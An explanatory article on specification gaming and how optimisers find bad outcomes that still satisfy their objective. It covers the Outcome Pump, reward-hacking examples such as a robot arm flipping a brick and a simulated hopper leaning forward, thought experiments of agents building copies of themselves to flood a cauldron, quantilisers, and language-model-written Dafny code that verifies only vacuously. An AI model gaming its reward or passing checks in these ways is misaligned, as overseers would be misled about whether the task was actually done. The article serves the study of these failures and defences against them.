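# When good and bad outcomes satisfy the same objective: judging outcomes, judging plans

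## What does it mean for good and bad outcomes to satisfy the same objective?

People who build an AI system have to express what they want in a form a machine can act on. They may write a condition for it to reach, a suite of tests for its code to pass, a rubric for marking its answers, or a reward function, which is a formula that awards points for what the system does. Each of these is a specification, a written or coded statement of what the system is to achieve. Specifications are too short to include everything people care about, so very different results can fully satisfy the same one, including some that the designers hoped for and others that may horrify them.

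Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, illustrate the gap with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, with no damage to the mug or anything else. Rudner and Toner call this the ideal specification. The design specification is what the designer actually programs, which might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and deducts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. They use "revealed specification" for what the robot turns out to do. Only the design specification is a specification in the sense given above, because it is the only one anybody has built into the system.

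The gap can also arise without machines. Rudner and Toner describe a compulsory training course in which management wants staff to understand a topic and requires them to attend a session once a year, but the staff mostly ignore it. Staff who learned a great deal would have met the requirement equally well.

### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a much-discussed illustration in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and understands no English. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a stated outcome occurs, so its owner only ever experiences a future in which that outcome occurred. If the owner connects the pump to a coin and enters "heads" as the condition, the coin comes up heads. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if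 the condition is too improbable, the pump breaks down before the condition comes true.

The pump also has a graded mode, in which the owner gives each outcome its own chance of a reset. Suppose heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance. A fair coin lands each way half the time, so 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of all tries end in heads without a reset, and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 end in tails without one. The odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, an outcome's new probability is its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of avoiding a reset, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. A plain condition is the special case in which the chance of avoiding a reset is 1 for every outcome that meets the condition and 0 for the rest.

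In the story, the owner's elderly mother is in a burning building, and the owner, who uses a wheelchair, cannot go in. The owner holds up a photograph of her, lets the pump's scanners match it to a body, and sets the graded mode to distance, so that the chance of a reset falls as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air and rapidly away from where the centre was, which scores very well. The pump also has a safeguard, a Regret Button, and any future in which the owner presses it almost certainly resets, but a burning beam kills the owner before they can reach the button.

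Yudkowsky then changes the wish to rule out explosions, but the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck, so she is again outside the building without being rescued. The wish leaves out more than her survival. The owner would rather have her safe than badly burned, and would rather a firefighter led her out than a monster that left her traumatised. The owner also cares about the family dog, though less than about her. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

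The word "entire" may be too strong. A wish for her to be outside, alive and in good health would already exclude most of the horrors, and how much the remaining omissions matter depends on how hard the device pushes towards strange futures. Even so, distance from a building leaves out most of what we mean by a rescue, and the person making the wish does not notice this because blowing up the building never occurs to them as a way of helping.

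In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay because people had begun to present it as proof that he and MIRI once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He rejects that reading and writes that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of what people value, which is roughly the length of the shortest full description of it. That complexity is relevant to what one would have to get a machine to want, but the essay makes no claim about what a machine could predict or understand.

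The note is part of a longer dispute. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asked whether MIRI's researchers should have grown more optimistic once GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, seemed to follow human directions and keep within moral constraints fairly well. He too denies ever saying that MIRI thought AIs would not understand human values. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, he argues that if people had a legible function that reliably rated outcomes, a machine would only need to care about that function, and pointing at a function is simple. Yudkowsky answers that the function would not change the complexity of what has to end up inside the machine, and that nobody knows how to make a machine care about a chosen thing. Barnett accepts the parable itself but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how hard it is to build a machine with the right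 aims.

### Four ways out of the building

Intended value is how good an outcome is by the standards of the people who set the objective, whether or not they wrote those standards down. In a toy world, researchers can write the standards down and hide them from the system. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments for learning agents. Each environment has a performance function that the agent cannot see, which measures whether the agent behaves as the researchers intended. Outside such environments, nobody has this function, and estimates of intended value come from asking people or guessing.

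The satisfying set is all the outcomes that meet a given specification. Its value spread is the difference in intended value between its best and worst outcomes.

In this invented example, someone uses the pump with the simple condition that the mother must be more than 50 m from the centre of the building. Suppose only four outcomes meet it. Intended value runs from 0 to 100, and the last column gives each outcome's ordinary probability, given that the condition holds.

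| Outcome | Distance from centre | Intended value | Ordinary probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter carries her out unhurt | 51 m | 100 | 0.60 |
| She escapes with burns | 60 m | 60 | 0.25 |
| She jumps and breaks her legs | 55 m | 30 | 0.10 |
| An explosion throws her clear | 200 m | 0 | 0.05 |

The value spread is 100 − 0 = 100, as wide as the scale allows. The mean is 0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.10 × 30 + 0.05 × 0 = 78. The spread measures how much can go wrong while the condition still holds. The mean is the value the owner can expect if the four outcomes keep their ordinary proportions. A pump running on the plain condition would give this expected value, since it resets only the futures that fail the condition and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged.

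Patching works on this table because it has four rows and everyone can read them. If the explosion kills her, adding the requirement that she be alive removes the last row, which shrinks the spread to 70 and raises the mean to 78 ÷ 0.95, or about 82. In Yudkowsky's story, the patch fails because the next bad outcome was not on anybody's list.

### Points instead of a pass mark

The 50 m rule is a goal condition, which an outcome either meets or does not, so 51 m is as good as 200 m. A reward function gives outcomes more or fewer points, so it also ranks outcomes that a goal condition would treat alike. If the reward is distance, the explosion ranks first in the table and the unhurt rescue last, and a strong optimiser aims for the highest-ranked outcome. A reward function has no built-in pass mark, so defining its satisfying set requires adding a threshold or counting only the outcomes with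 the highest available score.

Distance in this example is a proxy, a measurable score that a system optimises in place of intended value. A system that learns from rewards adjusts its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A policy's return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Regret is how much less true return a policy chosen with the wrong reward function collects than the best policy does. If intended value is the true return and the best policy always gets the mother out unhurt, a policy that always ends in the explosion has a regret of 100.

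Designers use graded rewards, despite the trouble they bring, because an agent may learn nothing from a reward given only for success. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Their simplest reward was effectively a goal condition, with 1 for success and 0 for anything else. When each attempt began with both bricks on the table, the arm made no progress on the full task. Random movements almost never end in a stack, so the arm had no successes to learn from.

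The researchers therefore also rewarded partial progress. The arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for lifting that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for stacking it, and the reward rose smoothly between these values as the arm came closer. This scheme worked, but Popov and colleagues report several failures before arriving at it. In one, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for holding would have stopped before the reward for stacking began. In another, the arm flipped the brick over, because the formula for the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick.

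*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on DeepMind's website, later used the flip as an example. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. When the red block sits on the blue one, its bottom face is one block's height above the table. When the red block is upside down on the table, its bottom face points up and is also about one block's height above the table, if the blocks are the same size. The two outcomes earn nearly the same reward, but flipping the block is much easier than stacking it.

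Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller specification would also have required the top face of the red block to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both requirements are obvious once someone has seen the flip. They call this kind of behaviour specification gaming. Another name for it is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it.

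The last clause of that definition matters because a surprising solution can also be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which startled human experts and proved pivotal. They place the two on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell one kind of solution from the other. In Go, the specification is to win, which is also what the designers want, so a clever move has almost no value spread to exploit.

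The same is nearly true of stacking bricks, and Popov and colleagues eventually made the plain 1-or-0 reward work by starting training attempts at points partway along successful runs. The arm therefore often started close to a finished stack, and it learned the whole task within a million steps of simulated experience. "Bricks stacked" covers almost everything anyone wants from the task, whereas "more than 50 m away" covers very little of what anyone wants from a rescue.

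### Judging the result, the plan or the steps

The overseer is the person, model or procedure that supplies the evaluation, which can happen at different points. Outcome-level evaluation scores the result, regardless of how it came about. For example, the overseer waits until the mother is outside, then measures her distance or examines her injuries. Plan-level evaluation scores a proposed course of action before anyone carries it out, based on what the overseer expects to happen. Here the overseer reads a proposal to ignite the gas main, foresees that the mother would die, and rejects it. Process-level evaluation scores the steps actually taken, one by one or as a whole. In this case the overseer watches the rescue and marks down the jump from the window, even if the mother lands unhurt.

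Research on language models makes a similar distinction between results and steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome-based approaches as supervising the final result, and process-based approaches as supervising each step of the reasoning, including the one that states the answer. A right answer reached through faulty reasoning passes an outcome check but fails a process check. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines outcome supervision slightly more broadly, as revealing only the total reward for a complete run, which could include points earned along the way. Both definitions concern work that a system has already produced, so a proposal that nobody has yet acted on needs its own category.

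An overseer's choice of when to judge is separate from the choice of what standard to use. An overseer who checks only the 50 m rule passes all four outcomes in the table. One who scores intended value gives them 100, 60, 30 and 0. Those scores are accurate, but they come too late to save the mother in the explosion. Judging the plan happens early enough to save her, but it helps only if the overseer also applies standards that the rule leaves out. An overseer who asks only whether she will end up more than 50 m away would approve the gas main plan as readily as the firefighter plan.

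## Why does stronger optimisation often find the bad outcomes?

A specification that admits both good and bad outcomes does no harm until something picks one of them. In the invented rescue above, the four outcomes that meet the 50 m condition have an expected value of 78 if they occur in their usual proportions. A maximiser always takes the highest-scoring option, so if its score is distance, it chooses the explosion every time. The expected value then drops to 0, even though the four outcomes and their value spread haven't changed.

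A quantiliser is a compromise between leaving things to chance and maximising. It ranks the ordinary outcomes by score, keeps a top fraction of them, and draws one at random from those. Suppose it keeps the top half. Counting from the farthest outcome, the explosion, the burns and the broken legs have a combined ordinary probability of 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the remaining 0.10 comes from the firefighter's 0.60. Dividing each share by 0.5 makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

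| Outcome, farthest first | Ordinary probability | Share in the top half | Quantiliser's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion (200 m) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Burns (60 m) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Broken legs (55 m) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Firefighter (51 m) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With the same intended values, the expected value is 0.10 × 0 + 0.50 × 60 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.20 × 100 = 56. The chance of the explosion has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10.

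Distance is an unusually bad proxy here. Most proxies correlate with intended value in ordinary cases, which is why people use them, but hard optimisation can make even these proxies unreliable.

### Why the highest score is often strange

*Edge instantiation*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes how maximisers tend to choose extreme cases. In its central example, Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, with the AI learning to recognise smiles from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score counts faces, so the system can fit in the most by making each one as small as possible.

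The AI researcher Stuart Russell has pointed out that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. This claim is stronger than saying that "smile" is ambiguous. Ambiguity means a random pick from everything that counts as a smile might look odd, whereas Russell's point gives a systematic reason for the highest-scoring pick to be odd.

The same tendency appears when a designer patches the problem. In another of the article's examples, somebody tells an agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water and stop. The agent floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. The designer then forbids it to move more than 50 kg of material, so it uses its 50 kg to build other agents, which flood the workplace instead.

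These are thought experiments, and the article presents the problem as a hypothesis about advanced agents. It adds that early tests might miss the problem, because a weak agent whose goal is to produce smiles may have no better method than making people happy. The agent then appears to work as intended until it can do something stranger.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states part of this argument as a theorem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Increasing any attribute uses up more of a shared budget, so the person cannot have everything. Each attribute also has a minimum level. A robot receives a proxy that rewards more of every attribute it includes but omits at least one. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its maximum,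 or keeps raising the proxy without limit.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Utility, the model's term for intended value, is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

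With invented starting values, suppose revenue and engagement quality are at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Their squares add up to 100, and utility is 16. As the robot shifts resources to the named pair, all four attributes reach 5 and utility reaches its maximum of 20. The proxy can still rise, so the robot continues. When the named pair is at 7 and the omitted pair at 1, utility is back to 16. If the floor is 0, the proxy peaks with the named pair at about 7.07 each and the omitted pair at 0, where utility is about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot of the example also shows utility rising, levelling off and then falling. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the proxy names.

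Wherever the robot settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed budget to raise a named attribute and get a higher score.

That may or may not be a disaster, and the main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads somewhere either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any chosen level, however low, full optimisation of any such proxy ends below it, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

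The proof extends the argument about floors. Because the set is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still reduce the omitted attribute to increase a named one, which raises the score further. The highest-scoring states must therefore lie outside the set, where utility is below the chosen level. The condition might hold because of diminishing returns, for example, where each further unit of budget put into an attribute adds less utility than the last.

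The result depends on attributes competing for something. If a route planner ignores the colour of the car, repainting it won't improve the route. Some omitted attributes improve along with the named ones, as when a factory that cuts accidents also has calmer staff. A high floor also limits the damage, which is why utility in the example fell only to 14.1. The theorem also assumes that more of a named attribute always raises the proxy, and that the robot maximises the proxy fully. A weaker robot might happen to stop near 20. The four rescues fit the model only if distance and health compete, so that no possible future puts the mother 200 m away and unhurt.

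Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive remedies by changing these assumptions. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. But to do this, the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

Their other remedy is for the person to update the proxy at regular intervals by naming the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of budget spent on them. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level *s* is 1/(2*s*), so it starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two. The designers named the right pair at first, but mistakenly kept that proxy after all four attributes had reached 5, when every sensitivity was 0.1 and no further trade between them could raise utility.

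This remedy guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the person's updates, and does not interfere with those updates. A wasteful robot might destroy a lot of diversity for very little revenue, and the safest response would then be to switch it off immediately. Combining both remedies works better in theory. If the person repeatedly names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves all other attributes unchanged, the process converges on the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both sets of assumptions would be hard to meet in practice.

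### Stopping at good enough

If the trouble comes from pushing a score to its limit, a designer might tell the system to stop earlier. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes as behaviour organised around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) sets out the standard version, in which an agent explores until it finds an action whose value is above a threshold, then keeps choosing that action. The agent therefore doesn't have to examine every option.

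A satisficer with a threshold of 50 m accepts all four rescues, and its rule doesn't determine which one it finds first. The expected value is 78 if its search follows ordinary chance, but the value is 0 if it starts with explosives. The threshold alone therefore guarantees only the value of the worst acceptable outcome. Raising the threshold can lead to worse outcomes when the score is a poor proxy, since a threshold of 100 m accepts only the explosion.

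*Edge instantiation* gives further reasons to doubt that satisficing is safe. Suppose an agent gets 1 point if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water earns no more points, but the agent can still maximise the probability of getting the one point. If building copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron would raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, it will do so.

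The designer might instead have the agent accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room also passes that test, and some internal step may favour flooding for an unrelated reason, such as using less disk space. The agent might also build a maximiser to do the work, since a maximiser would easily meet the threshold.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) adds a rule for choosing among acceptable options. Its agents aim to bring the expected totals of several measures into a target range, then use separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the options that meet that target. This gives the designer some control over which acceptable outcome the agent picks, but someone still has to write the safety criteria, which can also be incomplete.

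### Quantilisers and their bound

A quantiliser also settles for less than the maximum, but it has a definite rule for choosing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which came from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as the probability that a human would take it. It keeps only the top fraction *q* of this distribution, so *q* was 0.5 in the rescue example. At *q* = 1 it reproduces the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions on the list.

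Taylor's guarantee concerns costs that the score ignores. Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *c*(*a*) its hidden cost, which may be zero but never negative. The quantiliser gives an action in the top fraction a probability of at most γ(*a*)/*q*, and gives every other action 0. Its expected cost is the sum over all actions of probability times cost. Replacing each probability by its upper limit can only make that sum larger, so

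expected cost ≤ Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

The last sum is the expected cost under the base distribution. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times. The bound applies even if we don't know what the hidden cost is.

In the rescue example, we can measure how bad an outcome is by its shortfall from 100. The shortfall averages 22 under ordinary chance and 44 under the quantiliser, exactly the factor of 2 that the bound allows. The quantiliser reaches this limit because the only outcome it makes less likely is the firefighter's rescue, the only one with no shortfall.

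Quantilising looks better when the score carries some useful information. Suppose the mother stays in the building and dies in half of all ordinary futures, and the other half divides among the four rescues as before. Ordinary chance then has an expected value of 39. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 discards the futures in which she stays inside and keeps the others in their ordinary proportions, which gives 78, while a maximiser still gets 0.

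The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one in a million ordinary actions leads to catastrophe, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.001 may raise the chance to one in a thousand. If the base distribution contains no useful actions, ranking them cannot produce one. MIRI adds that quantilisers perform badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Repetition matters because the factors multiply, so ten independent choices with *q* = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution.

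In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when quantilising gives the best guarantee. He splits true performance into the explicit reward that the designer wrote down and an implicit reward that the designer left out. The average implicit loss of the human demonstrations is at most *k*. When the implicit reward can only subtract from performance, a quantiliser's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus *k*/*q*.

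Suppose *k* = 1 and plain imitation earns an explicit reward of 50, so the guarantee is 49. If *q* = 0.1 raises the explicit reward to 70, the guarantee rises to 60. If *q* = 0.01 raises it to 80, the guarantee falls to −20.

This changes if the designer has also left out possible benefits. When implicit losses have a limit but implicit gains do not, Carey shows that either maximising or imitating gives a better guarantee than quantilising. When neither has a limit, only imitating gives any guarantee. In a blog post on the same results, *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey considered this unlimited case the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have complicated effects far into the future. That leaves quantilisers with narrower tasks, and he was unsure whether any important task would qualify.

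Carey also tested quantilisers in three games where he changed the reward. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, but its true performance depended on staying up and moving along. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Maximisers also gamed the rewards in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, and the quantilisers beat them in all three games.

The comparison with imitation was less favourable. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation in Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two games. The theory offered a guarantee only for Video Pinball. Carey notes that his quantilisers learned from samples of the base distribution and only approximated the ideal rule, so the experiment was not a clean test of the theorem. Still, the results suggest that much of the protection came from imitating people.

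### Gillen's bigger target

A designer still has to choose *q*. Gillen (2023) argues in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that the choice should depend on how reliable the proxy is. Designers can test a proxy on ordinary cases set aside during training and use the results to calculate an upper limit, called a generalisation bound, on its average error under the base distribution. Call this limit *k*. An error's size is never negative, so it can replace the cost in Taylor's argument, and the average error over the quantiliser's choices is at most *k*/*q*. If *k* is 1 point and *q* is 0.1, the proxy is off by at most 10 points on average.

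More utility functions are good enough for a softer optimiser than for a maximiser, which needs one that is right about even its strangest options. A softer optimiser can use any utility function that is accurate enough on ordinary behaviour, and its designers can leave it uncertain about matters unrelated to its task.

Taylor had already derived a version of this result from the average error. Gillen extends it to an agent that holds a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The agent considers every utility function consistent with the generalisation bound and chooses the policy with the highest expected value in the worst case. This policy is often a quantiliser, but sometimes it also excludes the top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy. If the agent in the rescue example excluded the explosion for this reason and filled its top half from the other outcomes,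 the probabilities would be 0.50 for burns, 0.20 for broken legs and 0.30 for the firefighter. The expected value would be 66 instead of 56.

Commenters on Gillen's post mostly accept the mathematics but question how much it achieves. One points out that almost any method of restraining an optimiser is optimal for some worst-case problem, so researchers still have to decide which worst case resembles the real one. Another says the method limits the damage without removing it, and that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimise a little more. Gillen agrees about the temptation, but hopes people will be slower to change a *q* that comes from theory than one picked by hand.

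A third commenter points out that each step of a long plan may be fairly ordinary even when the whole sequence is not. Gillen suggests drawing each step given the steps before it, so that the whole plan follows the right distribution. The commenter doubts that plans often divide cleanly into steps.

Loose bounds are another practical problem. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of an image classifier whose estimated true error was 1.8%. With a bound nine times too high, an agent would need a *q* nine times larger to keep the same guarantee, and could lose most of the benefit of optimising.

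### How much error is too much?

The quantiliser bound allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for errors that follow a known pattern. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In these results, a score is the intended value plus an error, and the effect of optimisation depends on how often each takes extreme values. If extreme values are more common in the intended value than in the error, a very high score usually reflects high intended value, so optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then becomes harmful, because the top scores increasingly come from large errors.

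*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) studies a similar effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is commonly used to train language models on people's judgements. In its model, the reward combines an answer's true acceptability with a spurious component. Training multiplies the ordinary probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, much as the Outcome Pump does in its graded mode, and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The paper gives an example with two possible answers where this reweighting lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

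If we apply the same formula to distance in the rescue example, the probability of the explosion rises from 0.05 to about 0.18 with λ = 100 m, and to about 0.99 with λ = 20 m. A quantiliser can multiply a probability by at most 1/*q*, but here the multiplier depends on the score, so a freak result of 200 m becomes much more likely.

Limiting how far the trained system departs from its starting point gives some protection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) derives a bound using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width *M* and the divergence is *d*, the average error can change by at most *M* × √(*d*/2). With *M* = 1 and *d* = 0.02, the maximum change is 0.1. According to the paper, the bound can be loose and does not guarantee that the system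 will improve at its task.

Small mistakes in a reward can cause serious trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a reward that gives a little credit for an instrumental goal, one worth reaching only as a step towards something else. In its example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward *M*, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Staying at the instrumental goal earns *M*/20 at every step. If each round trip takes much more than 20 steps, staying there earns more per step on average, so an agent that maximises average reward never goes on to the final goal.

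*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves more broadly that any misspecification, however small, allows a catastrophic proxy. The proof takes the true value function and changes it only in a tiny region around the worst outcome. In the rescue example, this would be like a score that rates the first three outcomes correctly at 100, 60 and 30 but gives the explosion 1,000. Ordinary tests might never include the explosion, but a maximiser would choose it. The paper acknowledges that this proxy is not a natural one, and predicts that most natural proxies will be well aligned if they meet a strict enough standard of accuracy. The theorem doesn't establish how often a designer would write such a proxy by accident.

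## How can a goal or test suite be checked for what it leaves out?

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists and writes the specification "the output is sorted". For the input [3, 1, 2, 2], the intended output is [1, 2, 2, 3]. A program that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Adding "and contains the same items as the input" rules out the empty list, but [1, 2, 3] would still pass unless each item must appear as often as it does in the input.

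The longer specification still allows programs that give perfect output but that nobody would want to use. One such program shuffles the list at random until it is in order. Ten different items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting them would take that many shuffles on average. Another program sorts the list with code so tangled that nobody could safely change it.

Nobody can list everything a specification leaves out, but we can look for gaps by checking whether a solution passed for a trivial reason, testing whether deliberately broken solutions pass, or asking a more careful and expensive judge to review some of the solutions that passed. These checks suit specifications that a solution either meets or fails, while reward functions, which rank solutions, need other methods.

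### Passing for a trivial reason

An empty list counts as sorted because the rule concerns neighbouring items and the list has none. Logicians call such a pass vacuous. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a rule that an acknowledgement must eventually follow every request. A system that never makes a request obeys the rule, but its designers learn nothing about whether acknowledgements work.

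A vacuity check replaces part of the rule and tests whether the verdict changes. In the rule that an acknowledgement must follow every request, the check might replace the acknowledgement with something impossible. A system that makes requests will then fail, but one that makes none will still pass, which shows that the part about acknowledgements had no effect on the original verdict. In principle the replacement could be anything, but if the part occurs only once in the rule, it is enough to try "always true" or "always false", depending on where the part stands. Parts that occur several times are harder, and researchers have proposed several competing definitions of vacuity for them.

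We can do the same with sorting. The rule is that in every neighbouring pair, the first item is no larger than the second. If we replace the condition on each pair with "false", the empty list still passes, so its original pass was vacuous. The list [1, 2, 2, 3] now fails, so its original pass depended on the order of its items.

Gurfinkel and Chechik quote IBM researchers who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

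Something similar happens when language models write code for formal verification, in which a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets its specification on every valid input. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer can add postconditions, which state what must be true of a result. Without postconditions, Dafny can still prove, for example, that the program will finish running, but it has no general statement about the result to prove.

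Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced another team's method for writing verified code, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They ran it ten times on each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The Dafny verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The prompt, copied from the original method, includes an example that has no postconditions and whose expected results Dafny assumes instead of proving. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single verification rate, not the method itself.

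They also applied a stricter test, which requires at least one postcondition to mention a condition defined in a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed it. A good postcondition can fail this test if it is written directly in the code, so the other 98.1% were not necessarily meaningless. The test can also pass a useless condition that is defined in the specification file. In one of their examples, the condition for a correct maximum requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] satisfies it.

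Vempaty and colleagues built their own system so that everything it delivered would pass this test, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. They treat these failures as a rough sign that the specifications missed part of the requirement, since other faults could also make a program fail.

Most coding agents work with ordinary test suites instead of formal rules. A test command can report success because it found no tests to run, much as a rule about requests can be satisfied by a system that never makes one. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, notes that vacuity checks for formal rules are largely automatic and that nothing equivalent exists for test suites. It suggests a tool that would check whether any given test had constrained anything, but doesn't attempt to build one.

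Such a tool would miss many weak specifications. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of training language models to write verified Dafny programs, analysed 115 failures. Only 4 involved trivial specifications. Another 51 failed verification, and 60 were weak, which usually meant that the program verified but its specification required less than the reference version did.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives an example of a weak specification for convolution, a standard way of combining two lists of numbers into a third. The specification fixes only the length of the output, so if the inputs have 3 and 4 numbers, any 6 numbers satisfy it. A vacuity check may miss this problem because the specification does reject outputs of the wrong length.

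### Trying broken solutions

Weak conditions are easier to spot when we try them on wrong answers. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a condition that a list's length must be at least 0. No list has a negative length, so the condition holds whether the program is correct or faulty.

Mutation testing generates wrong answers to test a specification against. A tool makes many copies of a working program and introduces a small change into each, such as a reversed comparison or a missing line. These altered copies are called mutants, and the specification is said to kill the ones it rejects. If a mutant survives, the specification may have a gap.

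Here are four altered versions of the sorting program, with their output for the input [3, 1, 2, 2]. Both specifications accept the original.

| Altered version | Output | "Sorted" | "Sorted, with the same items" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts in reverse | [3, 2, 2, 1] | Fail | Fail |
| Drops the last item | [1, 2, 2] | Pass | Fail |
| Returns nothing | [] | Pass | Fail |
| Shuffles until sorted | [1, 2, 2, 3] | Pass | Pass |

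The short specification rules out one of the four, and the longer one rules out three. The shuffler passes both because neither includes a speed requirement. Most mutation tools make much smaller changes, so a designer would usually have to add the shuffler by hand, and one who had never thought about speed probably wouldn't.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies this method to Dafny specifications. Its opening example is a program that returns the items two lists have in common. If someone deletes the code that adds items to the result, the program always returns an empty list, but Dafny still verifies it. This is because the specification requires every item in the result to be in both lists but doesn't require every shared item to be in the result.

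Their tool produced 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants. Among the survivors, 11,035 were in parts of programs that had postconditions. That was too many to read, so the researchers examined 284 of them from 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours. They found that 77 revealed weak specifications and 157 were equivalent to the original program, meaning that the change didn't affect its behaviour. They couldn't reach a firm conclusion about the other 50.

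The 77 mutants came from just five weak specifications. Four were for programs that language models had written, and three of those four specifications accepted an empty list as a valid answer. The fifth was for a program that inserts a value into a search tree, and it did not require the new value to be in the tree afterwards.

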